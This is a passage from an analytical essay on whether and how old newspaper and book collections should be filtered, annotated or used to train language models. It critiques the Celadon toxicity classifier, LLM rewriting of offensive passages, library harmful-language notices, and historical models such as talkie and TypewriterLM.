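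Encoders don't preserve the source either, but people usually train or adapt them for narrower tasks, which makes them easier to test. For example, Dell and colleagues adapted an encoder to recognise articles about politics and checked it against 1,473 articles that research assistants had labelled by hand. It scored 83.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of political articles it found with the share of its selections that were correct. Someone worried about prejudice could run the same kind of test separately on articles about different groups of people. A chatbot is harder to test because nobody can list everything its users will ask. This defence of encoders is weaker for one released for general use, since its makers cannot foresee its uses either.

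A ban on all generative training would also rule out some harmless projects. Silcock and colleagues found that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude were often excellent at correcting OCR errors, and they were tuning an open model to do the same for *Newswire*. Such a model is generative, but its task is to restore what the newspaper printed, so replacing an offensive word with a polite one would falsify the record. For this task, a training corpus with the original wording is better than a filtered one.

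The group's reasoning would therefore support a slightly different warning, against training models whose output affects people today without any sign that it derives from old newspapers. That warning would cover the hiring encoder but not the OCR corrector. It would be harder to apply, because developers know before training whether a model will generate text, but cannot know whether someone else will later put a released model into a chatbot. The word "generative" is sensible in a rough warning to people who build general assistants, provided that the documentation also mentions the exceptions. All three datasets have CC BY licences, so a developer with a good reason to depart from the advice is free to do so.

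## The case for filtering or rewriting the text first

The datasheets for American Stories and Newswire call for filtering. A developer who wanted to do it could start with *Toxicity of the Commons*, in which Arnett, Jones and two colleagues describe a filter in detail. They built it at the French company PleIAs for the older parts of Common Corpus, a training collection of about two trillion tokens. Its sources include Chronicling America, the newspaper collection behind American Stories (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, *Common Corpus*, 2025).

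Arnett and colleagues share the worry that a model trained on old text will repeat its prejudices, but they still want to train on it. Developers who use only public-domain text can't discard doubtful material as freely as those who use web text, because they have much less to choose from and most of it is old. Arnett and colleagues also argue that for models people can download, safety has to start with the training text. A company that runs its own chatbot can screen the answers before users see them, but it can't do this for a model running on someone else's computer, and users can easily undo the model's safety training.

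### Why web classifiers misjudge old text

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores text from 0 to 1 for hateful, discriminatory or violent content. Arnett and colleagues tried an existing one, made for modern web text, on a sample from Common Corpus. A passage from Deuteronomy about what the Israelites may eat scored 0.99, perhaps because the classifier had been trained on little archaic English. A French description of church bells, full of capital letters and garbled accents, scored 0.97. A news report of a drunken man who attacked his mother with a razor scored 0.99, although the reporter called the attack a "dreadful act".

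The classifier also reacted to words such as "fear" and "army", which may often appear near abuse online but are ordinary in a newspaper. A word list that includes "bitch" would make a similar mistake in one newspaper collection, where the word always meant a dog or another animal. These are selected examples without an error rate, so they don't show how often such filters fail.

Henderson, Krass and colleagues had already objected in 2022 that filters ignored context. A judge in a harassment case may need to quote a slur to explain the ruling, and a filter based on a word list would discard the whole judgment. For their *Pile of Law*, a 256-gigabyte collection of legal text, they proposed learning filtering rules from the law, since courts and governments have long had to decide which private or offensive details to publish. Old newspapers have no comparable rules to learn from, so Arnett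 and colleagues wrote their own scale.

### Two million labels and fifteen human checks

They took 2 million passages from 13 collections in nine languages and ran a program to correct OCR errors. Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, then scored each passage on five dimensions: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, ability, and violence. The scores mean roughly the following:

- 0: any stereotypes or violence appear only in an objective account;
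- 1: the passage implies prejudice or suggests violence indirectly;
- 2: it clearly expresses prejudice, but without aggression or an attempt to spread it;
- 3: it overtly promotes hatred or the superiority of one group, or calls for violence.

The model had to judge attitudes and ignore vulgar words, so an outdated name by itself did not raise the score. The human annotators followed the same rule and gave a 0 to a report that a "Chinaman" had crossed a river with a vegetable wagon.

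Those annotators labelled just 15 passages, all from American newspapers, as a standard for choosing the model and its instructions. Nobody checked the other eight languages in this way. The human labelling was also a bit careless. Three passages have a comment about the word "Chinaman", which appears in none of them. The annotators gave a column advising women to exercise a 3 for gender, the score for overt hatred. A story about four drunken Native American men in a grocery shop has a human origin score of 0 in one appendix and 2 in another, while Llama gave it 3 for both race and origin.

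Arnett and colleagues say they could not afford to have people verify the rest, and that using a model spared people from reading unpleasant text. Both reasons are fair, but some of the published labels are plainly wrong. For example, one writer demanded that nuns be free to leave their convents and marry, but Llama misclassified the convents as prisons and gave the passage a gender score of 3.

Some of the passages may be modern. One, supposedly from an American newspaper collection that ends in 1963, describes a terrorist who was "radicalized online" and recruits on social media. Another, an anti-Catholic forgery of a Jesuit oath, breaks off into a chatbot's refusal to continue. A language model presumably added this text during OCR correction or labelling. Such additions would matter most for prejudice against disabled people, where the training set had only 325 passages with the top score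 and both published examples read like modern prose.

### How Celadon learned from the labels

Llama took 205 minutes to label 100,000 passages on one graphics processor, which is far too slow for a corpus of billions of passages. The team used Llama's labels to train Celadon, a classifier with about 140 million parameters that labels the same number of passages in five minutes. They trained it on 640,808 passages, after discarding many harmless ones to keep them from dominating the training set. Even so, 93% of the remaining passages had a score of 0 for race.

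With so many zeros, a classifier can do well by nearly always answering 0. To counter this, Arnett and colleagues adjusted the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. For each dimension it is:

L = −Σ *wᵢ* *yᵢ* log(*ŷᵢ*)

Here *i* runs over the four possible scores. The label *yᵢ* is 1 for the score Llama gave and 0 for the others, and *ŷᵢ* is the probability that Celadon assigned to score *i*. The penalty is therefore large when Celadon thought the right answer unlikely. The weight *wᵢ* depends on past mistakes:

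*wᵢ* = 4 × log(1 + *Eᵢ*) / Σₖ log(1 + *Eₖ*)

*Eᵢ* is the number of passages that Celadon wrongly gave score *i*, plus the number that should have had score *i* but got another. The weight increases with the number of these mistakes.

The formula probably did little for the worst passages. In the final test on race, 5,305 mistakes involved score 0 and 1,524 involved score 3. The logarithm shrinks that gap, giving weights of about 1.07 for score 0 and 0.92 for score 3. These figures are only illustrative because the weights changed during training, but they give the rare, severe passages slightly less weight than the harmless ones. Weights based on rarity would have favoured the severe passages much more.

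Celadon agreed with Llama on ability for 98.5% of the 133,298 passages held back for testing. Always answering 0 would have achieved 98.0%, so Arnett and colleagues prefer weighted accuracy, the average of Celadon's success rates on the four scores. It ranged from 0.697 for ability to 0.745 for violence, with race at 0.734.

The top score matters most for a filter. Llama gave 2,565 of the test passages a 3 for race, meaning overtly racist. Celadon gave 1,641 of them (64%) the same score, but it rated 544 (21%) as harmless, with a score of 0. Since the test labels also came from Llama, these figures measure agreement between two models, and agreement with people could be lower.

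### What the thresholds catch

After scoring a passage, the pipeline adds up the five scores. The total decides the treatment:

| Total | Class | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3, with no single score of 3 | No toxicity | Keep unchanged |
| 3 from a single score, or 4 to 6 | Mild toxicity | Keep, with a content warning |
| 7 to 15 | Toxic | Llama reviews and rewrites |

Some invented passages show how this works:

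| Race | Gender | Religion | Ability | Violence | Total | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | No toxicity |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Mild |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | Mild |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 | Toxic |

The third passage could be an editorial that calls for a lynching. It counts as mild even though it has the highest possible scores for both race and violence. The fourth could be a rambling essay that expresses old-fashioned opinions about nearly everybody, none of them aggressively, and Llama would rewrite it. Because no score exceeds 3, a passage needs points on at least three dimensions to reach 7, so hatred of a single group on a single ground can't reach 7, however extreme it is.

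Arnett and colleagues set lenient thresholds because both Llama and Celadon might be oversensitive and they wanted to preserve the historical character of the text. These are good reasons to ignore a doubtful 1 or 2, but weaker reasons to add up the scores. A rule that also sent every passage with a 3, the top score, for review would catch the lynching editorial. It should not add too much reviewing, since Llama gave a 3 on any one dimension to at most 3% of the passages in each collection.

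For each passage in the mild class, Llama writes a warning that explains why the passage might be harmful, and both go into the training text. The warning is meant to help a model learn to reason about prejudice as well as reproduce it. This is sensible because the warning restores some of the context that a newspaper's name and date give a human reader. Nobody seems to have tested whether these warnings work.

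### What rewriting does to the record

For the toxic class, Llama is instructed to remove the offensive content while staying close to the original style and wording. The results are poor in both published examples.

The first is a newspaper item about Langston, a Black politician who was contesting a congressional seat in Virginia. The writer says, using a slur, that the administration had become good at disposing of Black politicians in a way that pleased white Republicans. Llama's version says instead that the administration is good at "addressing the concerns of African American leaders". It also omits that Langston was Black and changes his claim that opponents "stole votes" to say that they "mishandled" them.

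The second is an article on the South that criticises white people for living off the labour of Black people. Llama replaced "whites" with "wealthy landowners" and "blacks" with "laborers", so the article no longer mentions race. It also no longer makes sense, because the wealthy landowners refuse manual work even when poverty "stares them in the face".

Neither passage would have qualified for rewriting by the human scores, which total 3 for the first and 2 for the second. Passages that do qualify would presumably need larger changes. Arnett and colleagues note that when a passage contains only a toxic belief, Llama replaces it with an "anti-toxic" text, so an argument for segregation could become an argument against it in the same Victorian prose.

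Rewriting doesn't harm historians who work from the archive, because the library still has the original. But a model trained on the rewritten text would learn a false history, and people ask chatbots about history too. Rewriting is also poorly suited to training historical language models, one of the uses that Langlais and colleagues suggest for Common Corpus.

Dropping the worst passages would be simpler and more honest. Passages that reach 7 are probably rare enough that a developer would hardly miss them, even though the scarcity of public-domain text is an argument for keeping them.

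### What has happened since

*Toxicity of the Commons* is about preparing data, and its four authors did not train a generative model to see whether the treatment helped. All of them also worked on *Common Corpus*, which reports that they used Celadon to filter the public-domain text. That collection has some Arabic, Russian and Greek, which Celadon was not trained on.

This time the team trained two generative models, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters. It tested them on grammar, story endings and cause and effect, but not on offensive output. It also compared them with models of similar size, such as Google's Gemma 3, which differ in far more than filtering. To find out what the filter achieved, someone would have to train the same model on filtered and unfiltered text and compare the output.

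Other developers have since used Celadon, not always correctly. In *The German Commons*, Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) assembled 155 billion tokens of German text, over 80% of it from news and cultural collections that are mostly historical. They ran Celadon on 385,467 sample paragraphs and concluded that the corpus had only minimal toxic content, because no paragraph scored above 3 in any category. But 3 is the highest score Celadon can give in a category, so no paragraph could have scored above it. They describe a scale from 0 to 7 and treat 0 to 3 as non-toxic, so they seem to have applied the thresholds for the total score to each category.

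Gienapp and colleagues report a less reassuring result in their own table. Celadon rated about 1% of the paragraphs, a few thousand in all, as overtly hateful about race or origin (a score of 3). The researchers state in the datasheet that all the data "is intended for pretraining".

Other projects use different filtering rules. For *Apertus* (2025), a multilingual language model, the developers counted any toxicity score above 0 as harmful when they trained their classifiers. They then removed the 5% of web documents in each language with the highest predicted scores. This removes the same share whether a language has a lot of hateful text or almost none. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), another openly licensed corpus, has separate settings for each source. It applies a toxicity threshold to court cases and web pages but none to the Biodiversity Heritage Library, a collection of natural history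 books and journals, many of them old.

### Words that offend only in context

Celadon's scale deliberately leaves out words that have become offensive, although these make up much of the retained language in old newspapers. A Dutch project studied these words. Cultural AI's *Dataset Card for Contentious Contexts Corpus* (2021) describes about 2,700 excerpts from Dutch newspapers printed between 1890 and 1941, each with one possibly offensive word highlighted. Annotators saw five sentences of context and judged whether the word was contentious by current standards. In the card's sample entry, three of seven annotators said no, two said yes and two did not know.

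In *LLMs as Annotators*, Zhao, Siro and Hollink tested whether language models could make the same judgments. They compared the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B with those of experts and paid volunteers on 2,090 of the excerpts, covering 88 words. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts scored 0.58 among themselves and the volunteers 0.51. With the best instructions, GPT-4o reached 0.53 and Llama 0.50, so the models agreed with people about as well as the volunteers agreed with each other.

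Much of this comes from the easy cases, the 1,254 excerpts on which the annotators were unanimous. Both models matched the experts on 99% of those. The annotators disagreed on the other 40% of excerpts, so no filter could agree with all of them.

Whether many of the difficult words are offensive depends on what they describe. *Inheems* ("indigenous") can be derogatory for a person but is neutral for a plant. In one excerpt *koppensneller* ("headhunter") was a type of knife, and *primitief* described the condition of a plantation. The models often flagged such uses anyway. GPT-4o labelled 44 of the 88 words contentious more often than people did, and 11 less often.

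The wording of the instructions also affected the results. With the original annotation guidelines in English and no request for reasons, Llama was right 65% of the time and wrongly flagged over 40% of the harmless excerpts. With a short instruction in Dutch, its accuracy rose to 83%, but it missed half of the contentious excerpts. Choosing the instructions by accuracy alone would therefore produce a much weaker filter.

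Both models date from 2024, and current ones may well handle the knife and plantation examples better, but better models would not settle the cases on which people disagree. Zhao and colleagues recommend that a model flag possible cases and an expert make the final decision. This is practical for a museum catalogue but not for a corpus the size of American Stories.

### What a datasheet should ask for

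Developers who follow the advice to do "additional filtering" could end up with very different text depending on which of these methods they choose. The thresholds in *Toxicity of the Commons* would leave the lynching editorial in the corpus with a warning attached, while a 5% cut might well remove it. A developer who read Celadon's scale as Gienapp and colleagues did would find nothing to remove. None of these filters would address words that have merely changed in meaning, which were part of Dell and colleagues' reason for advising against generative training.

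A useful datasheet would therefore name the classifier and its version, the score that triggers action, and the action itself. For example:

"Before training a general-purpose chatbot, score every passage with Celadon. Review any passage that scores 3 on any dimension, and remove it if the score is right. Do not rewrite passages. Publish a list of what you removed."

The datasheet should also warn that the filter will miss some passages. On race, this rule would miss 36% of the passages that Llama rated 3, unless they scored 3 on another dimension. Reviewing everything that scored 2 or more would still miss 26% and take much longer.

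Better still, the corpus makers could run the classifier themselves and publish the scores alongside the unaltered text. Celadon would take about four and a half days to score American Stories on one graphics processor, assuming passages of 512 tokens and the speed its makers report. Historians could ignore the scores, and developers could set thresholds to suit their models without each having to run the classifier again.

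## The case for open release with a notice about harmful language

The Boston newspapers come close to that arrangement. Boston Public Library released them in 2026 with the Institutional Data Initiative, a group at the Harvard Law School Library that turns library collections into datasets. The release keeps the original wording and puts information about each item in separate columns, but none of the columns has toxicity scores. In their report, the makers neither ask for filtering nor advise against any kind of training. They attach a notice about harmful language and let users decide how to filter and use the text.

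They clearly expect some of those users to train models. *Historical Newspapers Dataset Released*, the announcement on Digital Commonwealth, which hosts the scans, lists "AI model training" as a use alongside computational linguistics and historical research. Boston Public Library expects the data to improve searches for its patrons first, and hopes it could later support tools that answer questions such as "What was the public reaction to the Great Boston Fire?"

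### One notice for the texts and one for the catalogue

In the first of the report's two notices about language, Cargnelutti and colleagues warn that the newspapers may contain outdated, offensive or harmful language and some inaccurate information. They kept the original wording to preserve context and help researchers, and they encourage "critical awareness and cultural sensitivity". They add that the collection was not assembled to give a balanced view of any topic.

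The second notice covers the catalogue descriptions, and in it the makers accept some responsibility on behalf of libraries. They acknowledge that cataloguers may have added biased wording of their own or left out important perspectives, and that the choice of what to collect is "not always neutral". The makers took some of the notice's wording from Harvard Library's statement on harmful language in its collections.

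Libraries have good reason to treat their own descriptions differently from the materials they hold, because they can correct a description, but changing a newspaper would falsify it. Harvard Library's current statement, *Respectful Language*, updated in May 2026, discusses only descriptions and invites readers to report disrespectful ones for staff to review. The library has also dropped a standard subject heading, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard Library ends use of subject heading illegal alien*. Denver Public Library's *Acknowledgement of Harmful Descriptions in Library Practices* explains that the library likewise corrects its subject headings but leaves the materials unchanged.

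The Harvard initiative had already published almost the same two notices with an earlier and much larger collection. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library, with 242 billion tokens. Unlike the newspaper report, it also asks users to take "special care" to choose research and training methods that account for offensive language. This adds advice about use to the content notice, but the report does not name any suitable methods.

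At first, users of the books also had to accept a noncommercial licence and share their contact details, because the initiative wanted to involve them in deciding how to publish the full collection. It did not present these conditions as a response to the offensive language.

Developers have since trained models on the books. *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) mentions talkie, a historical language model, and K2-V2, a modern reasoning model whose developers used the books as a source of long documents.

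Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, which all develop generative models, helped fund the newspaper project, as did the trading firm Jane Street. Microsoft and OpenAI had also funded the work on the books. In both cases the money was unrestricted, which normally means the recipient decides how to spend it.

A group with these funders has little incentive to discourage model training, but I would not infer much from that. The notices follow ordinary library practice, and a commercial AI company is unlikely to have asked for a noncommercial licence. The initiative also openly listed more accurate and reliable AI tools among its goals when it launched (Library Innovation Lab, 2024).

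### Tags that find words without judging them

The makers tagged the newspapers with word lists designed as search aids. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US government agency, introduced the list on race and ethnicity to help people search Chronicling America. In NEH's *Race and Ethnicity Keyword Thesaurus for Chronicling America* (2022), Samantha Gilmore, the doctoral student who completed the project, reports that a search for "African American" returned 671 results, while a search for "Negro" returned 2,686,588. A student who knew only the modern term would have missed almost all of these results.

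The dataset records which listed terms appear in each item in the Boston newspapers, and how often. Cargnelutti and colleagues call the matches "naive", since a reader cannot tell from a word alone how the writer meant it.

The list's own entries show how misleading a match could be. According to *African American Keywords for Chronicling America*, on NEH's education site EDSITEment, Black newspapers used "Colored", "Negro" and "Afro-American" for their own communities, and one paper was called *The Colored American*. In Spanish-language papers, "negro" might describe a bird or a piece of clothing. An abolitionist paper would match "slave" in nearly every issue, while an editorial that called a group of immigrants dirty might contain none of the listed words.

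A developer who deleted every matching item would therefore lose much of the Black press and keep a good deal of hostile writing.

The tags are still useful for deciding which items to read. A developer could draw a few hundred matching items at random, check how many are hostile, and draw a second sample from items without a match to see what the list misses. This would take a few days and give a much better idea of the corpus than the notice does.

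### How museums label a historical term

Museums have more freedom than newspaper archives, because their staff write the descriptions that appear online. Dau and Zimmermann, advisers at the Reiss-Engelhorn-Museen in Germany, worry in *Artificial intelligence and museum data* that AI systems will adopt racist or colonial terms from these descriptions if museums publish them without context. They recommend giving a present-day term first, then the historical term, labelled as historical, with an explanation of what is wrong with it.

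Here is an invented record for a pair of snow goggles:

| Field | Old record | New record |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Eskimo snow goggles | Inuit snow goggles |
| Historical title | None | "Eskimo snow goggles" (historical designation, 1908) |
| Note | None | Outsiders used "Eskimo" for several Arctic peoples. Many Inuit consider it offensive. |
| Description | Primitive goggles of carved bone. | Carved bone goggles with narrow slits that reduce glare from snow. The 1908 inventory called them "primitive", a colonial-era judgement that ignores how well they work. |

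A visitor who searches for either name will find the goggles, and a historian can still see what the museum called them in 1908. The new description is also better because it explains what the slits are for.

A museum with half a million records needs help finding the ones that need a notice. DE-BIAS, a European project, built a tool that searches catalogue records for offensive terms and explains their history and how people regard them today. *Don't Erase, Inform!* (Menis-Mastromichalakis et al., 2025) describes how the project compiled its vocabulary of these terms with marginalised communities, researchers and heritage professionals. The tool combines this vocabulary with language models and has processed more than 7.9 million records.

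For the goggles, such a tool could flag and explain "Eskimo" and "primitive". A curator would still have to find out who made the goggles, because the right current name depends on that. "Inuit" would be wrong for a pair made by Yupik people in Alaska, whom outsiders also called Eskimos.

### What reaches the model

The main objection to relying on a notice is that it is written for human readers and is not part of the text a model is trained on. The newspaper dataset has one row for each scanned page, with columns for the text, the year, the city and the matches from the word lists. A developer preparing training text would normally take the text column, join its entries and cut the result into samples of equal length.

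At 4,096 tokens per sample, a common size, the 16.3 billion tokens would make about 4 million samples. None of them would include the notice, because it is in the documentation, and only one would if the makers pasted it at the top of the text.

The developer sees the notice and could act on it, but "critical awareness" is advice for someone reading an article. It is unclear how a developer should apply it when preparing 4 million samples, and the makers do not explain.

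A developer could restore some of the context. The dataset includes the year and usually the place of publication, so a program could insert a label such as "Boston newspaper, 1856" into the text. One label per page would add very little text, but an average page has about 11,000 tokens and would span about three samples, only one of which would have the label.

Labelling each of the 83.1 million items would work better. At ten tokens per label, this would add about 5% to the corpus, and a typical sample would contain around twenty labels. A model could then learn to associate the language of 1856 with that year. But the labels would not indicate that a claim about Irish immigrants was false, so the model would still get less from them than a human reader gets from the notice.

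Lowry-Duda and colleagues tried something similar with the Harvard books. They object to the way developers often discard title pages, footnotes and publishers' notices, and they prefer to mark such material and let users choose. Their version has tags inside the text that give, for example, each paragraph's language and whether it duplicates another paragraph. None of the tags concerns harmful language, although the format could easily accommodate one. An invented example might be:

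`<p data-language="eng" data-note="outdated racial terms">`

Such a tag would help only if the developer kept it. Lowry-Duda and colleagues also provide a plain version of the books without tags, front matter or back matter. If a later editor had written a foreword about the author's racism, the plain version would omit it but keep the author's text. I suspect many developers will choose this version because it is the easiest to use.

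Dau and Zimmermann anticipate this problem. They recommend machine-readable labels but note that these have no binding standard, and that the programs that collect web pages for AI companies take everything they find. They therefore want the explanation in the main text, next to the term.

In the record for the goggles, the historical title and the note about "Eskimo" are in separate fields, so a program that splits the fields could put them in different samples. The word "primitive" is less likely to be separated from its explanation, because both are in the same sentence. A museum that took the objection seriously would write the whole record that way: "The museum's 1908 inventory used the name 'Eskimo', which many Inuit consider offensive."

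Writing explanations by hand for 83 million newspaper items would be impractical, and inserting them into the articles would alter the historical record. A library could have a language model write the explanations for a separate training copy, much as Arnett and colleagues did for mildly toxic passages, but someone would need to check a sample.

### Whether models need these collections

If libraries and museums responded to the objection by keeping their collections away from AI developers, the developers would use whatever else they could find. Dau and Zimmermann reject a general block on AI crawlers partly for this reason. They argue that public museums have a duty to share their knowledge, and that museum content can correct speculation and misinformation.

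In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti and colleagues point out that most training data comes from the English-speaking web and that developers often ignore its origin. The Harvard books have detailed records of their origin and cover more than 250 languages, and about half of the volumes are not in English. The Boston newspapers include nearly a million items in Yiddish. A developer who wants a model to write good Yiddish cannot easily replace them with web pages.

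I find this convincing for museum descriptions that curators have recently revised and for languages with little text online, but less so for old newspapers in English. An article from 1880 is excellent evidence of what people read then, but a decent modern web page would be a more reliable guide to tuberculosis, since Robert Koch did not identify the bacterium until 1882. The makers of the newspaper dataset acknowledge in their notice that some of the content is inaccurate.

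Advice against generative training would not keep the newspapers out of AI tools. A chatbot could answer the library's question about the Great Boston Fire by searching the collection and quoting articles from November 1872, without being trained on them.

The strongest support for open release would be evidence that models trained on these collections are more accurate. infoDOCKET's *A new research initiative from the Harvard Law School Library* (2024) quotes the initiative's promise to research how the newspapers affect the "behavior and information recall of AI models". The 2026 newspaper report covers the scanning software and the dataset but includes no such experiment.

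## The case for training on such text on purpose

Some researchers want to train on old newspapers and books because the language is out of date. They build historical language models, which are generative models trained only on text from before a chosen cutoff date. A model of 1913 that never used the prejudiced language of 1913 would be a poor model of the period, so its makers need that language as much as historians do. Dell and colleagues listed a "historically-oriented language model" among the good uses of American Stories.

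Under this view, restrictions apply to the model instead of the corpus. A library would release its newspapers without advising against generative training, and whoever trained a model on them would decide who may use the model, for what, and with what warning.

### What a model without hindsight is for

The training data of any modern language model includes the fact that war came a year after the Munich Agreement of 1938. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight, because a model cannot forget what it learned in training. Their group at the University of Zurich therefore trains models from scratch on text from before a cutoff date. Such a model has no later knowledge to suppress, a point *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) makes about Polish. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* likewise pretrains a separate small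 model for each of its five periods.

Suppose an economist wants to know whether newspapers in 1913 gave readers any reason to expect a European war. If a modern model finds warning signs in them, it may be picking out passages that seem important only because war broke out in 1914. A model trained only on text from 1913 or earlier can't be influenced by that hindsight.

Filtering would undermine this kind of research. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) worry about later material leaking into the training text and bringing "post-1913 social values" with it. A toxicity filter would introduce such values deliberately, since someone in the 2020s would decide which opinions were too hateful to keep. Rewriting the text, as with the article about Langston, would also add present-day wording.

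Some researchers also want to test how well models generalise beyond their training data. When a modern model solves a programming problem, the solution may have been in the web text it was trained on. Training a model only on text from before 1931 rules this out. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) gave such models a few short Python programs as examples, then asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. They did far worse than models trained on the web, although they improved slowly with size. They solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the example program encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

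The programming test doesn't depend on offensive language, because removing every racist editorial from the corpus would not give the model any more information about computers. The argument for keeping the original wording therefore rests on the study of past discourse, and a team interested only in generalisation could filter its text with little loss.

### Three models and what they know

Levine and colleagues released talkie in April 2026, and Luo and colleagues had put their model, TypewriterLM, online by late May. Two outside summaries of the Zurich group's project page, SourcePulse's *history-llms* and one on daily.dev, describe the plans for releasing its model, Ranke-4B.

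| | talkie | Ranke-4B | TypewriterLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13 billion | 4 billion | 7.24 billion |
| Training text | 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases | 80 billion tokens | 54 billion tokens, 97.68% from Institutional Books |
| Cutoff | End of 1930 | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 | 1913 |
| Later training | Period manuals, then a modern model as judge | Period text only | Answers built from the words of period sources |
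| Release | Base and chat versions free to download | Planned, with access limited to researchers | Models and training data free to download |
| Warning | Output may offend | Models will reproduce racism and misogyny | Output may offend; guardrails promised for later releases |

TypewriterLM's training text comes almost entirely from the Harvard book collection, whose makers asked users to take "special care" over offensive language. Luo and colleagues describe removing library stamps, web addresses and scanning errors, but not offensive wording.

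Both teams tested whether their models really stop at the cutoff by measuring how much a description of an event surprises them. The measure is bits per byte:

BPB = NLL / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the sum of −ln *p* over all the tokens in the description, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each. For example, if a model gives an 80-byte description an overall probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, the surprise is 100/80, or 1.25 bits per byte. Levine and colleagues found that surprise for talkie increased for events after 1930, especially in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise in historical models around their cutoffs, while a modern Llama model showed almost no change from one decade to the next.

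Small amounts of later information still get past the cutoffs. An earlier, smaller talkie had learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, and the released version has learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM had learned about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to a journal that began before 1913 and continued after that year, because the catalogue dated every volume by the first issue. In *History LLMs*, a forum thread started by iamwil (2025), Göttlich explained that his team guards against such errors by using the latest date when a document has several possible dates.

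The bigger problem is probably that the models give so little correct information about the period. Luo and colleagues tested them on 1,744 historical events. The chat version of talkie gave the right year and some correct further information for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff. The better of the two TypewriterLM chat versions did so for 6.2%, so it would be an unreliable source for a researcher asking about politics in 1913.

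### How a modern judge changes the voice

A newly pretrained model continues a text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers normally teach it to do so by training it on thousands of sample conversations, but these would introduce modern facts and manners into a historical model. Levine and colleagues therefore used old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They turned passages into question-and-answer pairs and trained talkie on those.

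They then used modern models to train talkie further. They generated various requests, such as summarising a document, and talkie answered them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and the team trained talkie to give more answers of the kind it judged better. Claude's average rating for how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, the team trained talkie on selected conversations between talkie and a larger Claude model.

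After this process, the earlier, smaller talkie was "speaking in listicles", the numbered lists common on websites. A judge can have this effect without writing any of the answers. If it scores tidy lists slightly higher, training will push the model towards them, even though its pretraining text contained few.

The same could happen to opinions. A modern judge might give a contemptuous remark about Irish immigrants a low score, and over many rounds of training talkie would learn not to make such remarks. Levine and colleagues report ratings only for following instructions, so it is unclear whether this happened. A historian could check by giving the same unfinished sentences to talkie and to the base model, which was trained without Claude as a judge, and comparing the completions. The team hopes eventually to use its own historical models as judges.

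Luo and colleagues tried to keep all modern language out of the answers. They accepted an answer only if every word in it came from the source passage or from a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". An answer based on a passage about salting ham could not contain "refrigerate" unless the passage did, even though cooks in 1913 knew the word. A modern model still wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples. For a larger set of 287,860, a version of TypewriterLM wrote the questions and a language model discarded the incoherent ones.

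The restriction seems to have done little harm to the model's answers. The better version of TypewriterLM won 46.5% of its paired comparisons with GPT-1900, a smaller historical model tuned on freely written modern answers. The judge was again a modern model, which may have been biased toward modern-sounding answers.

The historian Benjamin Breen, who tested talkie before its release, thinks period manuals made its chat persona sound more like conversation in a late Victorian parlour (Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*). When he asked 100 copies of talkie what year it was, the median answer was around 1860, although the corpus runs to 1930. He suggests training a version on the records of London's Old Bailey court instead, which would give it the conversational habits of witnesses and accused criminals. That version would presumably be ruder but more useful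 for some purposes.

### How well models write like the past

To be useful for research, these models have to represent the past better than a modern model imitating it. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a test of this with 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. They picked books at random from Institutional Books, removed famous authors, and added texts from underrepresented perspectives, including the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and books published in Bombay and Tokyo.

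Of the questions, 359 require the model to fill in missing text, 273 to write a passage or a line of dialogue, and 234 to show knowledge, reasoning or proper caution about what nobody yet knew. Each question specifies a context, often including the kind of author. One is about how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, to be answered as the nationalist historian Baman Das Basu might have in 1922. Basu credited Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before. One wrong answer, from a British government report of 1882, credits Macaulay. Both answers are genuine period prose, so a model that only imitates old-fashioned English would have no basis for choosing between them.

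Underwood and colleagues scored the models in two ways. Where they could read a model's probabilities, they checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the authentic answer than to any of three to seven wrong ones. The base version of talkie did best, choosing correctly on 39.5% of the fill-in questions and 24.9% of the writing questions. A model of the same design trained on web text scored 18.2% and 13.6%. Guessing would be right between 12.5% and 25% of the time on questions with one authentic answer, so talkie's result on the writing questions is not impressive.

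Talkie's lead may also come from overlap between its training data and the test. The test's texts come largely from Institutional Books, and Levine and colleagues drew on the work of the initiative that published that collection. If talkie trained on some of the same books, it would assign their exact sentences a higher probability. Underwood and colleagues checked four other models for memorised passages and found none, but they did not check talkie.

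The second method let the models write their own answers, and Claude models compared these with authentic ones. For the harder questions, Underwood and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model, which works like chess ratings. Each answer *i* gets a strength *sᵢ*, and the probability that it beats answer *j* is:

P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*sᵢ*) / (exp(*sᵢ*) + exp(*sⱼ*))

A lead of 1.1 in strength means winning about 75% of comparisons. The researchers first ranked the authentic and wrong answers against each other, then placed each model's answer on the resulting scale. They set the scale so that authentic answers average 90 out of 100.

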